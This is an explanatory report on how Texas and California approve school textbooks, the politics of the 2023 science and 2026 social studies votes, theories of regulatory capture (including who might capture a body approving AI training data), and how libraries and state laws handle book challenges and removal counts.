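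The California Department of Education's *Instructional Materials Evaluation and Adoption* describes review panels of about 7 to 12 people, mostly classroom teachers, with subject experts to advise on content. Each reviewer reads the materials alone, then meets the others to agree on a report. An advisory body, the Instructional Quality Commission, studies the reports and makes its own recommendations. The commission holds two public hearings, and the State Board of Education holds a third before it votes. The timetable in the department's *Instructional Materials Adoption Process* allows 19 months from the opening of reviewer applications to the vote.

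| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | 15 members, elected by district | 11 members, appointed by the governor |
| Grades | Kindergarten to 12 | Kindergarten to 8 |
| Who picks reviewers | Board members nominate, rank and veto | Board appoints, on the commission's advice |
| When reviews happen | Every year | After a new curriculum framework in the subject |
| What approval brings | Access to the extra $40 per pupil | A place on an advisory list |
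| Books off the list | Allowed unless formally rejected | Allowed if they pass the social content rules |

Those social content rules are a separate check that applies to every book in California's public schools. State law requires textbooks to portray the contributions of women and of many ethnic and other groups, and to encourage thrift, fire prevention and the humane treatment of animals. Like California, Texas judges textbooks on more than accuracy and teaching quality, but its rules promote different values. In February 2023, its board began to require materials to present positive aspects of the United States and its "abundant natural resources".

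### The eighth-grade science vote of 2023

Later that year the Texas board chose new science books under the older procedure, because House Bill 1605 left that round of adoption in place. Standards from 2021 required eighth graders, for the first time, to learn about climate change and to describe how human activities "can" influence it. Twelve publishers submitted eighth-grade courses. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that at a hearing in August a Republican member asked whether pupils should learn about the benefits of burning fossil fuels, while Democrats wanted books that emphasised the scientific consensus.

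The Texas State Board of Education met as a committee on Tuesday, November 14, 2023, and went through the submissions one publisher at a time. The *Report of the State Board of Education Committee of the Full Board* (2023) lists each motion. Members voted to remove nine of the twelve eighth-grade courses, leaving those from Savvas, McGraw-Hill and Houghton Mifflin Harcourt. On Friday, after publishers had offered changes, the board restored two of the nine, from Accelerate Learning and Summit K-12, bringing the total to five.

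The Texas Tribune reports that the board rejected books mainly because they included policy solutions to climate change or came from companies with environmental policies. Low scores from reviewers also counted against some of them. Julie Pickren, a Republican, moved to remove Discovery Education's course because the company had an initiative aligned with the United Nations' development goals. She thought this might violate state laws against such corporate policies. Patricia Hardy, also a Republican, objected to a lesson from Green Ninja, a small publisher, that asked pupils to warn friends and family about extreme weather. She complained that it treated the link between climate change and extreme weather as settled science. Scientists, including the state's own climatologist, have found that climate change makes several kinds of extreme weather in Texas worse.

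The publishers mostly responded by editing their materials. Green Ninja changed the lesson, according to the Texas Freedom Network's *Science Textbook Vote Sends a Message* (2023), but the board still rejected the course. Discovery Education removed a reference to fossil fuels and the greenhouse effect from its sixth-grade book, which was also rejected. McGraw-Hill deleted diagrams of human evolutionary lineage from its high school biology book, which the committee had also removed, and got the book back on the list. These details come from the Texas Freedom Network, a progressive advocacy group, and the National Center for Science Education's *Everything's bigger in Texas, including ideological attacks on science textbooks*. Both groups had campaigned for the books.

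The reviewers' scores can't explain why the board did not approve Green Ninja. In its reply to the state's quality review, Green Ninja (2023) reported full marks for coverage of the standards and on every rubric. Accelerate Learning's eighth-grade course, which the board approved, has the same 100% coverage score in the official list, the Texas Education Agency's *Proclamation 2024*.

But climate change doesn't explain all seven rejections either. The committee removed the courses from Carolina Biological, Kiddom and School-it! unanimously, with the votes of Democrats who had defended teaching about climate change. The National Center for Science Education looked for objections to climate content and found none on the record against those three courses or a fourth rejected course, from TPS Publishing. There is good evidence that the decision was political for Discovery Education, Green Ninja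 and EduSmart, which members criticised for showing oil and gas in a bad light. Ordinary complaints about quality may well explain the other four rejections.

### How a large state affects books elsewhere

Writing a textbook is expensive but selling another copy is cheap, so publishers want one book to serve as many states as possible. A publisher that has written a course to suit Texas will make a separate edition for other states only if the extra profit from selling a version that suits them better is greater than the cost of making it; otherwise, pupils in Ohio get the book that Texas approved.

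In the age of print, *E* was high. According to Education Week (2015), a few large adoption states essentially dictated the content of the main textbook series. They were also valuable customers because one vote could give a publisher access to a whole state, whereas in other states publishers had to persuade each district separately. According to APM Research Lab, Texas, California and Florida together provided about a quarter of publishers' revenue from school materials in one recent year.

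Digital publishing has lowered *E*, since a publisher can change a paragraph without a new print run. In science, *G* has probably risen. Texas is one of only six states that don't use a shared set of national science standards, so a book that follows those standards has a large market elsewhere. State editions are now routine. The committee's minutes from November 2023 include *Science Techbook for Texas*, *Texas Experience Science* and *McGraw Hill Texas Biology*. In 2020 Dana Goldstein of the *New York Times* compared the Texas and California editions of widely used American history textbooks and found hundreds of differences, some on politically sensitive subjects such as gun rights and race.

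Publishers say that Texas's influence on other states has diminished, according to iNFOnews' *Texas approves new textbooks after friction over fossil fuels*. They have a commercial reason to reassure customers in those states, but the separate editions support their claim. Texas probably still influences what other states get when a publisher is too small to maintain several versions, or when a change is too minor for buyers elsewhere to notice.

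Publishers can also meet a board's demands more easily now that books are cheap to edit. In 2023 publishers revised their books between a Tuesday and a Friday. With printed books, a board that disliked a passage would often have had to accept it or reject the whole book.

### How good the reviews are

The physicist Richard Feynman served on California's curriculum commission in the mid-1960s and described the work in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). He read all 17 feet of the mathematics books himself and found many of them careless or pointless. In one exercise, pupils had to add up the temperatures of stars. Other members had given their copies to groups of teachers and other volunteers and collected ratings. Feynman had no opinion of the third book in one three-book series because he hadn't received it. The publisher had missed the deadline and sent a cover with blank pages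 inside. Several reviewers had rated it anyway, slightly higher than the other two.

Feynman compared averaging California reviewers' textbook ratings to finding the length of the Emperor of China's nose by averaging the guesses of people who have never seen him. More guesses make the average steadier but no more accurate. His account is one man's recollection, written about twenty years after the event. California has since changed its procedure in ways that address his criticism fairly directly. Reviewers now train for up to four days and must defend their ratings to a panel.

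Workload is still a problem. Californians Together (2025) reported that more than 160 reviewers examined 67 programs for the 2025 mathematics adoption. With 7 to 12 people on a panel, each panel would have had roughly three to five programs, many of them covering several grades. The California Department of Education paid reviewers $100 a day, up to $800, for training and deliberation, but not for the weeks of reading in between. Of the 67 programs, 64 passed. Publishers had the criteria in advance and may have held back their weaker courses, but a list that includes 96% of submissions does little to help a district choose.

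The Fordham Institute, a think tank that supports academic standards and school choice, made the fullest case against adoption in *The Mad, Mad World of Textbook Adoption* (2004). It argued that reviewers with long checklists look for a mention of each required topic and have little time to judge whether the explanation is correct or readable, so publishers mention everything briefly. The cost of entering a state's competition, including sample copies and special editions, favours large companies, four of which controlled most of the market at the time. Because one decision covers the whole state, pressure groups also have a single target. Fordham recommended that states abolish adoption and let districts, schools or teachers choose.

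Fordham also noted that adoption states did no better on national tests, and often did worse. This is weak evidence, because many adoption states are in the South and had poorer pupils to begin with. Fordham's argument about checklists is stronger and still holds. A coverage score of 100% means that reviewers found every standard somewhere in the book, but the book may still teach them in a dull or confusing way. Spaces4Learning's *New Report Analyzes Curriculum Adoption Policies, Offers Guidance for States* (2019) describes a report from Chiefs for Change, a network of education officials, based on an analysis by the Johns Hopkins Institute for Education Policy. The report found that some states had not approved any highly rated curriculum in their latest reviews.

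Defenders reply that leaving the choice to districts is often worse. A district with three schools can't assemble a panel of mathematicians and experienced teachers, so its staff may rely on a sales presentation. State review at least guarantees that somebody has checked the book against the standards. Sandy Kress, a lawyer who helped draft the federal No Child Left Behind Act, told Education Week in 2015 that materials might no longer match the standards once districts chose their own.

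RAND surveyed more than 8,000 teachers a year and found that those in states that had belonged longest to a network promoting good materials were more likely to have, and to use, materials that match the standards. States chose to join the network, so they may have differed from the rest beforehand. Some of them, including Massachusetts and Nebraska, publish reviews without adopting anything, which suggests that good public information may account for much of the difference. According to Education Week (2022), the materials a district adopted were the best predictor of what its teachers used, but only a third of teachers regularly used an adopted textbook with little or no change.

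The argument that state approval lowers prices is plausible but hard to test. A state can negotiate for all its districts at once, and Oregon, Massachusetts and Idaho have master contracts that spare districts from bargaining separately. Texas law requires publishers to match the lowest price they offer anywhere in the country. This protects Texas but gives publishers a reason to refuse discounts elsewhere, since they would have to match them in Texas.

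The defenders' best argument is that the process is publicly accountable. Anyone can read the Texas standards, the reviewers' reports and the list of who testified, and can find out which member moved to remove which book. No leading AI developer publishes anything comparable about its training data. But the record has gaps. For most of the motions on November 14, including the one against Green Ninja, the committee's minutes don't include the reasons or the names of those who voted in favor. Parents who wanted to know why the board opposed a course that had received full marks had to rely on the recording of the meeting or on reporters who attended.

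## Who gains control of textbook boards

Capture means control of a public decision by an organised minority or an interested industry. People who lose a vote often call the winners captured, but if most voters want schools to teach more state history and elect a board that adds it, nobody has captured the board, even if historians think the result is poor. It is often hard to tell whether a member of a textbook board is acting for most voters or for a small organised group.

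### Why small groups can win

A person will usually take part in a public decision only if what they would gain, multiplied by the chance that their effort changes the outcome, is worth more than the effort. Suppose a rule would add $2 a year to the cost of books for each of 5 million pupils, and the money would be split equally between two publishers. Families would lose $10 million a year in total, but few parents would take a day off work to save $2. Each publisher would gain $5 million a year and could afford a lobbyist. The economist Mancur Olson set out this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

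The same reasoning applies when a belief is at stake. Someone who thinks a textbook will turn children against their faith or their country has a very large *b*, while most parents never open the book.

Low turnout raises *p*. Each of the 15 members of the Texas board represents about two million people, few of whom could name their member. In a district safe for one party, that party's primary decides the seat. Patricia Hardy, the Republican who objected to Green Ninja's lesson on extreme weather in 2023, lost her primary to Brandon Hall, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. Turnout in Texas's May 2026 primary runoffs was low even with a US Senate race on the ballot, according to Teach the Vote's *SBOE special-called meeting highlights philosophical divides*.

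Four questions help to distinguish capture from ordinary majority rule.

| Question | Suggests capture | Suggests majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| How many people voted and paid attention? | A low-turnout primary and little news coverage | A contested election in which the issue was prominent |
| Who supplied the objections? | One group or company wrote most of them | Many people with no connection to each other |
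| Did the board answer expert advice? | Members overrode it without giving evidence | Members followed it or explained why they didn't |
| Can the losers reopen the question? | Only after schools have bought the books | At a fixed date, or after the next election |

The answers can conflict, since an elected majority can ignore experts and a captured board can hold long hearings.

### The Gablers

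In 1961 Mel and Norma Gabler, a couple from Hawkins, Texas, began reviewing textbooks at their kitchen table after reading the ones their son's school had assigned. Neither had a college degree. Their organisation, Educational Research Analysts, looked for factual errors but also rated books from a conservative Christian point of view, preferring, for example, those that taught sexual abstinence to those that taught contraception.

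Texas rules gave the Gablers more power than two volunteers would normally have. Until 1983, members of the public could testify against a textbook but not in favour of one, so the board heard almost entirely from people who wanted changes. Publishers had to respond to the objections, and often the easiest way was to rewrite the passage.

In the early 1990s, the Gablers also found hundreds of factual errors in history books that official reviewers had passed, including a claim that President Truman ended the Korean War by dropping an atomic bomb. The state fined the publishers. The couple's influence over which objections reached the board fits the description of capture well, but they never had a vote, and the elected members who acted on their complaints may have agreed with them anyway.

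### Texas in 2010

A 2010 dispute in Texas was about the state's social studies standards, which determine what publishers must cover. Panels made up mostly of teachers wrote a draft, which members of the State Board of Education then amended more than a hundred times. They replaced "capitalism" with "free enterprise" and added the conservative revival of the 1980s and 1990s as a topic, including the Moral Majority and the National Rifle Association. Many historians asked for a delay, but the board adopted the standards in May by 9 votes to 5.

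One of the nine was Don McLeroy, a dentist who had led the conservative members. He had lost his primary in March to a more moderate Republican by less than one percentage point, but his term ran to the end of the year. His defeat is only weak evidence that the board had moved further than even Republican primary voters wanted, because the margin was narrow and the vote covered a single district.

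Jeremy Stern, who reviews history standards for the Fordham Institute, called Texas's 2010 standards "deeply ideological" and "very openly right-wing" (Schwartz, 2026, *Why Texas’ Fight Over Social Studies Standards Has National Consequences*). Fordham favours school choice, so this criticism didn't come only from the left. Stern thought a 2018 update was a good-faith attempt to move back towards the centre. The side that lost in 2010 therefore got another chance, but only after pupils had studied under the 2010 standards for eight years.

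### Hindu history in California

Many different groups have pressed California to change its textbooks. In 1985 the state refused every science book submitted for grades 7 and 8 after scientists complained that the coverage of evolution was weak. In 1990 Muslim, Jewish, Black and Christian groups all objected to the same series of history books, for different reasons. California's social content rules, which require books to portray many groups fairly, give each of these groups a legal basis for requesting changes.

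In 2005 two Hindu organisations asked for dozens of edits to sixth-grade books on ancient India. They wanted the books to play down caste and to question the theory that early speakers of Sanskrit had migrated into India. Where one book said that women had fewer rights than men, they proposed saying instead that men had different duties and rights from women. A historian advising the state supported most of the edits, and few other people were paying attention.

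Michael Witzel, a Sanskrit scholar at Harvard, then sent the board a letter of protest that about fifty other academics had signed. Groups representing Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, also opposed the edits. The state brought in more scholars and had Witzel and its original adviser review each disputed passage. In March 2006 the board rejected most of the contested changes. The Hindu American Foundation sued, and a judge found that the board had not properly adopted the regulations behind its review procedure, but he allowed the books to stay in use.

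In 2005, well-organised groups almost secured changes to the history that every sixth grader in California would read. They failed largely because an outside specialist happened to hear about the edits in time. The groups did have a reasonable complaint, because some of the books treated Hinduism carelessly. When the state revised its history guidelines in 2016, the dispute resumed, partly over whether to call the ancient region India or South Asia.

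### The Texas votes of 2026

Texas tried to revise its standards again in 2022. The draft included more on LGBTQ+ history and racial injustice, and the board postponed the work after conservative groups and lawmakers objected. It started again in 2025 with a plan that gives more time to Texas and the United States and less to world cultures. The board approved the plan 8 to 7, according to The Texas Tribune's *State Board of Education OKs Texas-heavy social studies plan* (2025). Two of the ten Republicans voted against it, and a majority had signalled support for a different plan two days earlier.

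A panel of nine content advisers guided the new draft. According to Teach the Vote's *SBOE continues work on social studies framework*, board members can appoint seven of them, and the state's higher education commissioner can appoint the other two. Teachers had led earlier revisions, but almost none of these advisers had taught in a Texas school. The Austin Chronicle reports that one of them, David Barton, founded an organisation that promotes the belief that the United States is meant to be a Christian nation.

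Another adviser, the historian Donald Frazier, directs a university centre that received $70,000 from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank that campaigned for the new approach. The foundation's 2024 tax filing listed the payment's purpose as developing state learning standards. The Texas Tribune reported that all five Democrats on the board asked for an independent investigation. Frazier replied that he only makes recommendations. Tom Maynard, one of the two Republicans who had appointed him, said there was no evidence of a quid pro quo.

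On June 26, 2026, the Texas State Board of Education approved a required reading list for every grade and new social studies standards for kindergarten to grade 8. A 2023 law required at least one work per grade, but the board chose about 200 works, according to Cave's *SBOE approves controversial Social Studies TEKS, literary works list at June meeting* (2026). The list includes the stories of Adam and Eve and the Prodigal Son. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Bible Stories, Revamped History for Texas Public Schools Approved* (2026) gives the vote on the list as 9–4, along party lines with two members absent, while Cave gives it as 9–5. The standards passed 9–5. Under them, third graders are to describe Moses as a law-giver, and sixth graders are to compare Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, with Moses in the Exodus story.

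The Texas State Board of Education (2026) said that teaching history in chronological order helps pupils understand how one event led to another, and that it had chosen books of lasting value. Supporters of the religious content argued that pupils can't understand American law or the country's founding without the Bible. Mark Chancey, a professor of religious studies, told Schwartz that Christianity was important to the founding but that the standards exaggerate its role. One third-grade standard on the origins of American law includes the Ten Commandments but not Roman law or English common law. Ashby (2026) reported in *Texas Jewish leaders object to “Judeo-Christian” Bible readings* that Jewish leaders objected that the reading list presents a mainly Christian perspective.

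The board corrected some of the draft's faults. One standard had listed the imprisonment of Japanese Americans among the home front's "contributions" to the Second World War, and members replaced that word with "changes". According to the San Antonio Current (2026), they also added Martin Luther King Jr. to a list of civil rights leaders and restored the expansion of slavery as the central cause of the Civil War.

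The board passed the high school standards on September 4 by 8 votes to 4. Mower reports in *Social studies rewrite approved* that most of the hundreds of changes were uncontroversial, and pupils will still learn about slavery and the civil rights movement. The main dispute was over religion. Pupils will have to describe the life and teachings of Jesus and Christianity's contributions to early America. They will have to explain early Islam in terms of Muhammad's "brutal military campaigns against Jewish and Christian tribes", the normalisation of slavery and the taking of women as harem slaves. The board did not restore a standard on Muslim contributions to algebra and astronomy that it had deleted in April.

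*Texas board OKs anti-Islamic rewrite of Texas social studies* (Edison, 2026) reports that at least three of the board's advisers warned against the passage on early Islam. Andrea Hutchison, who coordinates social studies for a school district, wrote that the passage does not "hold up to close historical scrutiny". Robert Koons, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, said that most non-religious scholars consider the source of its claims unreliable. Koons has been a senior fellow at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, so his warning would be hard to dismiss as liberal politics.

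Will Hickman, a Republican member, tried to delete the word "brutal" because the standards don't use it for other military campaigns. Hall answered that this would be "whitewashing history", and the amendment failed. Hall's answer was about tone and did not address Koons's doubts about the source. Aaron Kinsey, the Republican chair, said the new curriculum was more conservative but not radical.

### Was it capture?

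These decisions drew much attention, with nearly 500 people speaking at the June meetings. Texans had elected the board's Republican majority in partisan elections. Julie Pickren, a Republican member, described the September vote as the culmination of a decade of work by the legislature, the governor and the lieutenant governor, who are also elected. Edison (2026) reported in *Muslim Texans seek positive teachings of Islam* that Republicans had gained a seat by September because the governor appointed a Republican to replace a Democrat who resigned to run for the Texas House. The margin was four votes, so that seat didn't decide the outcome.

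The board's nine advisers gave it fewer than nine independent opinions. Kate Rogers, one of the advisers, told the board that some of the panel's changes had not gone to all its members. Jordan Adams, whom Kinsey had helped to appoint, submitted the panel's consensus document as his own recommendations, with what he called "comparatively minor amendments" (*Individual Work Product*, 2026). Texas AFT, a teachers' union that opposed the standards, complained in its *SBOE Preview* that the advisers' papers appeared online less than a week before the final meeting.

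Campaign groups also sent detailed edits, much as the Gablers had. In its *Recommendations for Draft 2 of 2026 Social Studies TEKS Review* (2026), Texas Values asked the board to restore a kindergarten phrase about the Pilgrims practising their faith in God and a fifth-grade line on the explorer who realised that Columbus had not reached Asia. The second request does not seem sectarian. The $70,000 grant is more troubling because the Democrats said nobody had disclosed it to the full board, though nobody has shown that it changed a standard.

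Opponents of the new social studies standards will have time to try again to change them. Schools will phase in the standards from 2030–31, and those for high school won't take effect until 2033–34 (Cave, 2026, *SBOE gives final approval to controversial social studies standards*). Lawsuits or a board with different members could change them before then, although publishers will have started writing books to match.

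The 2026 votes look more like an elected majority carrying out its party's programme than like capture, although a few conservative organisations had unusually good access to the drafting. The passage on early Islam is the hardest part to defend, because the board kept it against the advice of experts it had chosen. A majority can treat a religious minority unfairly without capture, and the four questions would not reveal this.

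### Publishers

Publishers want to sell books and keep competitors out, a simpler interest than campaigners have. In 1890 several of the largest schoolbook companies merged their lists to form the American Book Company, which soon controlled most of the market. Some states responded by fixing prices or printing their own books.

The market is still concentrated. Three of the five eighth-grade science courses that the Texas board approved in 2023 came from Savvas, McGraw-Hill and Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, which are among the largest school publishers, and two came from smaller companies. The cost of competing, which Fordham criticised, favours large companies even if every official is honest, so their share of approvals doesn't prove favouritism.

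Board members can also have ties to industry. Thomas Ratliff's defeat of McLeroy in 2010 weakened one organised interest, but Ratliff was a registered lobbyist whose clients included Microsoft. The state's attorney general concluded in 2011 that this made him ineligible to serve, but the opinion wasn't binding and Ratliff stayed on the board.

Texas now has a further conflict of interest because its education agency both runs the reviews and produces Bluebonnet Learning, which competes in them. Bluebonnet's first release needed more than 4,000 corrections, and Cave reports that the state expects to spend about $8.4 million to replace and revise printed materials. Many of the corrections may be trivial, but a reviewer with no stake in the product would have had more reason to look for errors before approval.

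### Which safeguards worked

The most successful safeguard was probably California's decision in 2006 to have scholars who disagreed debate specific passages. This forced each side to produce evidence, which the Texas board never had to do for its standard on early Islam. Texas has let supporters of a textbook testify since 1983, which also helped because board members could no longer mistake a one-sided hearing for public opinion.

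Limiting a board's powers has had mixed results. A 1995 Texas law restricted the board to checking books for factual accuracy, coverage of the standards and physical quality. Members who disliked a passage could still call it a factual error, and the 2023 law brought back a broader review of suitability. A 2011 law that let districts spend state money on books outside the approved list may have done more good, since it made control of the list less valuable. Texas partly reversed the 2011 law in 2025 by banning books the board rejects.

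Public records helped people detect influence more than prevent it. Journalists found the grant to Frazier's centre in a tax filing only after he had been advising the board for months. When a Democratic member asked when the board could discuss the grant, Kinsey said he had no information and did not expect to provide any. A rule requiring advisers to disclose such funding before their appointment would have been more useful.

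### Who might capture a body that approved training data

Developers would have the most money at stake and nearly all the information. A textbook reviewer can read the book, as Feynman did, but a regulator with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would depend on the developer's tools and staff to search it. Large developers like OpenAI and Google could also support rules that are expensive to follow, such as an audit of every source, because they could absorb the cost far more easily than the small open developers that currently disclose the most.

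Governments would have a political interest in controlling a national body that approved pretraining data, since it could affect every major model at once. Texas went from postponing a draft on racial injustice to requiring a list with Bible stories within only a few years. Governments can already influence models by publishing large amounts of text, as Waight and colleagues found for China. An approval body could find and limit such text, but a government that controlled the body could also use it to remove its critics' writing.

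Rights holders, such as book publishers and news companies, would gain from a rule that developers may train only on licensed text. They can fairly argue for payment, but a body set up to judge the content of a corpus could easily end up protecting their income instead. The largest developers might not object much, because they can afford licences that smaller competitors can't.

Campaign groups would have strong convictions but little money, though objections now cost very little to produce. The Gablers read each book themselves, whereas a group today could have an AI model write thousands of complaints overnight. Complaints about single pages would hardly affect a model, so a sensible campaigner would try to change a general rule, such as the words on a blocklist or the prompt that defines educational value. Adding one word could remove millions of pages. Few people would notice, because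 a missing page is harder to spot than an offensive paragraph in a child's textbook.

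## How libraries handle demands to remove a book

A textbook board reviews course materials before schools buy them, and chooses a few that whole classes must study. Library staff choose thousands of titles that nobody has to read, and the public mostly has its say afterwards, by challenging a book already on the shelf. American libraries have long handled these challenges in much the same way, but several states have recently rewritten the procedure for schools.

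### The procedure librarians recommend

The American Library Association (ALA), the main professional body for US librarians, publishes a model procedure that starts well before anyone complains about a book. A library first writes a selection policy stating what it collects, by what criteria and on whose authority. The ALA's *Guiding Principles for All Types of Libraries* advises the library's governing board to approve this policy. Trained librarians then use its criteria to choose individual titles. Leaving these choices to librarians makes it harder for board members to stock the shelves with their favourites. Setting the criteria before any dispute also makes it harder to invent a criterion to get rid of a particular book.

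Someone who objects to a book usually talks to a staff member and can then file a written challenge. The American Library Association's *Sample Reconsideration or Statement of Concern Form* asks whether the person examined the whole work, what they think it does well, what concerns them and what they want the library to do. The form creates a record, so an influential resident can't get a book removed with a private phone call.

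A committee then reads the entire book, consults reviews and judges it by the library's selection policy. The American Library Association's *Reconsideration Committees* recommends that committees have an odd number of members, to prevent ties, and that they weigh a book's faults against its merits instead of taking passages out of context. Patricia McCormick's *Sold*, a novel about a girl sold into sexual slavery, could look like pornography to someone who had read only a page of excerpts.

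The book stays in the collection during the review. Otherwise anyone could take a book away from other readers for months by filling in a form. The committee's report gives the reasons of both the majority and the minority, and the challenger gets a written answer. Under the American Library Association's *Statement of Policy*, no employee may remove a book on their own authority, and people who want to keep a book have the same right of appeal as people who want it removed. Arlington Public Library in Virginia follows a similar process, in which the committee has 30 days, or up to 180 when there are many requests, and the challenger then has 14 days to appeal to the director.

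This careful reading makes the procedure easy to overload. If five committee members spend eight hours each on a novel, one challenge takes 40 hours, and a list of 100 novels takes 4,000, or about two years of full-time work for one person. The American Library Association's *Formal Reconsideration* suggests limiting each form to one title, capping challenges per person (at three a year, for example) and setting how long a decision stands. But the ALA warns that if a district lets too few people file challenges, the rest may look for ways around the procedure.

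A parent with a sincere complaint might reasonably doubt that the process is neutral. The ALA advises staff to ask themselves after a challenge whether they kept the book accessible and gained allies, and it calls proponents of culture wars "intentionally cruel". It also prefers committees to deliberate in private with anonymous members. This protects the members from harassment, but outsiders have to trust the written reasons.

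### What Florida, Texas and Utah changed

Florida's House Bill 1069 of 2023 changed the review process by requiring schools to remove a library book within five school days if a parent or county resident objects that it is pornographic or depicts sexual conduct. The book must stay off the shelf until the district decides. Supporters can fairly say that children shouldn't keep borrowing pornography during the review, but the rule applies whether or not the allegation is true. If the district never reaches a decision, it has in effect removed the book.

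A parent who loses can ask the state to appoint a special magistrate at the district's expense. In 2024 the legislature limited people without children in the district's schools to one objection a month, close to the kind of cap the ALA suggests. A federal judge has since found parts of the 2023 law unconstitutionally vague.

Texas went further and changed how books get into school libraries. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 13* (2025) requires a district's elected trustees to approve every new title, bought or donated, at an open meeting after the public has had at least 30 days to look at the list. Replacements and extra copies are exempt. The trustees may also appoint an advisory council to make sure the catalogue reflects "local community values". Most of its voting members must be parents who don't work for the district, and the law provides for librarians and teachers only as nonvoting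 members.

In Texas, trustees must set up a council if the parents of 10% of pupils or 50 parents, whichever is fewer, ask for one. An earlier version of the bill required a petition from the parents of 20% of pupils. In a district of 50,000 pupils, the change lowered the threshold from the parents of 10,000 pupils to 50 parents.

Any parent, employee or resident of the district can challenge a book by explaining on a form how it violates the state's library standards. Pupils then lose access to the book until the district acts. The council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the trustees vote at their next open meeting. If they keep the book, they can ignore further challenges to it for two years.

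The Texas law improves on the ALA's model in one respect by requiring districts to post the minutes and a recording of every council meeting online. It also forbids schools from removing a book solely for its ideas or for the background of its author or characters. However, it prohibits any library material "containing indecent content or profane content", so a single passage could apparently be enough to ban a book. Trustees have to consider expert reviews of the book only if there are any.

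The law's effect on older books is disputed. The Texas Library Association's *SB 13 FAQs* (2025) says that districts don't have to review or remove books they bought under an approved policy. But the state standards must prohibit the "possession" as well as the purchase of the listed kinds of material, so a cautious district might well remove such books anyway.

State politicians can put pressure on a school district when its parent-led council doesn't give activists what they want, as happened in Lubbock, West Texas. The council there began reviewing flagged books in November 2025. By July, Charles Perry, a state senator who had helped write the law, had joined residents who called the district's process flawed, according to *Book bans take center stage at Lubbock ISD budget meeting* (Burt, 2026). *Patrick to Texas school districts* (Ardary, 2026) reports that in August the lieutenant governor,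 Dan Patrick, claimed that 80% of Texas districts were not complying with the law. He threatened new legislation unless districts removed books that he and some activists considered harmful.

Lubbock's trustees stood by their council (Burt, 2026, *As activists, lawmakers call on public schools to remove books from libraries*). By October, state senators were discussing a stricter law at a hearing (Zeeble, 2026, *Texas senators discuss tightening school library book law*). Perry and Patrick may have had good grounds to object to particular books, but their complaints are hard to reconcile with the idea that local parents should decide.

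Under Utah's House Bill 29 of 2024, every public school in the state must remove a book if three of the 41 school districts remove it because they find that it meets the legal definition of sensitive material. Removal by two districts and five charter schools has the same effect. The state board can vote to overturn the result. The first statewide list, in August 2024, had 13 titles, six of them by the fantasy novelist Sarah J. Maas. PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns against book removals, notes in *The Bills Igniting Book Bans* that Judy Blume's *Forever…* is now barred from every public school in Utah.

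A low threshold like this favours removal even when nearly every district would keep a book. Suppose all 41 districts reviewed the same novel independently, and each had a probability *p* of removing it. The chance that at least three would do so is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴¹ − 41*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ − 820*p*²(1 − *p*)³⁹. That comes to about 34% if *p* is 5%, and 79% if *p* is 10%. These figures illustrate how a small minority of districts can decide for the rest. They aren't forecasts, because real districts don't review every book or decide independently. The rule also gives districts no way to make the others stock a book, however many of them want it.

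### *And Tango Makes Three* in Escambia County

*And Tango Makes Three* (2005), by Peter Parnell and Justin Richardson, is a picture book about two male penguins at the Central Park Zoo who hatched an egg and raised the chick. Five public school libraries in Escambia County, Florida, had copies. According to Parnell and Richardson's lawsuit, which Publishers Weekly described in 2025, at least six of the district's librarians independently reviewed the book between 2006 and 2019 and judged it suitable.

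In 2022 one district employee began challenging library books, including *Tango*. The list had about 36 titles, according to Publishers Weekly, and later grew to more than a hundred. The employee argued that *Tango* violated Florida's Parental Rights in Education Act, which at the time barred teaching about sexual orientation or gender identity from kindergarten to third grade. Lending children a picture book is not obviously teaching, and in a 2024 settlement the state agreed that the act doesn't cover library books outside classroom instruction.

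The school board voted in February 2023 to remove *Tango* from the libraries. On the same day, it removed *All Boys Aren't Blue*, a memoir that its review committee had voted unanimously to keep in high schools, and *When Aidan Became a Brother*, which the committee had voted 4–1 to keep at every level. PEN America's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a separate lawsuit against the board, lists these votes. PEN America alleges that the board overruled its committees every time it removed an individual book. This is one side's account, but it is probably not invented, because committee votes are easy to check.

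House Bill 1069 wasn't yet in force, so the five-day rule can't explain the board's decision on *Tango*. The district had librarians, written challenges and review committees, much as the ALA recommends. But the board could overrule all of them, and three of its five members accepted one objection despite six approvals over 13 years. The authors' suit failed in federal court in September 2025, and they appealed.

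The district later stopped reviewing many books before removing them. According to PEN America's complaint, a challenge to the novel *Out of Darkness* kept it restricted for two and a half years, and a committee found it suitable for the two highest grades. In July 2025, the board removed it without a review, along with several hundred other titles. The board worked from state lists of books that at least one other Florida county had removed. Escambia in effect adopted Utah's rule with a threshold of one county instead of three districts, though no Florida law required it to.

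### Counting the removals

The American Library Association (ALA) and PEN America each publish a yearly count, and newspapers often quote the two side by side. The figures below come from the ALA's *Censorship by the Numbers* and from *PEN America* (Italie, 2026), an Associated Press article on PEN America's latest report.

| | ALA, calendar year 2025 | PEN America, school year 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
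| Places covered | Public, school and academic libraries | Public schools |
| Attempts at censorship | 713, of which 487 concerned books | Not counted |
| Different titles | 4,235 challenged | 7,370 banned |
| Bans | 5,668 | 11,982 |
| Temporary removal counts as a ban | No | Yes |

Suppose a resident gives a school district a list of 100 novels. The district takes them all off the shelves for a review, then returns 70 and discards 30. The ALA would record one attempt, 100 titles challenged and 30 bans, while PEN America would record 100 bans. If the same thing happened with the same list in a second district, the ALA would have two attempts and 60 bans and PEN America would have 200 bans, but the number of different titles would still be 100.

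State laws also affect the comparison, because Florida and Texas require schools to withhold some or all challenged books during the review. PEN America counts this as a ban even if the school later puts the book back.

This probably explains some of the latest rise. The Texas law took effect at the start of the 2025–26 school year, and PEN America counted 8,193 bans in the state that year (Ardary, 2026, *Texas schools banned more than 8,000 books, report says*), up from 1,781 the year before (School Library Journal, *PEN America Releases Latest Public Schools Book Ban Report*). Subtracting Texas from the national totals shows that bans elsewhere fell by about a quarter, from 5,089 to 3,789, even as the national count reached a record. All the bans nationwide came from 114 of the country's roughly 13,000 school districts (Hershberger, 2026, *School Book Bans Hit Record High Last Year*).

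Both counts miss cases. The ALA relies on news stories and confidential reports from librarians, and PEN America relies on public information. Kasey Meehan, who directs PEN America's programme, told Publishers Weekly that the group's count is "not going to catch everything".

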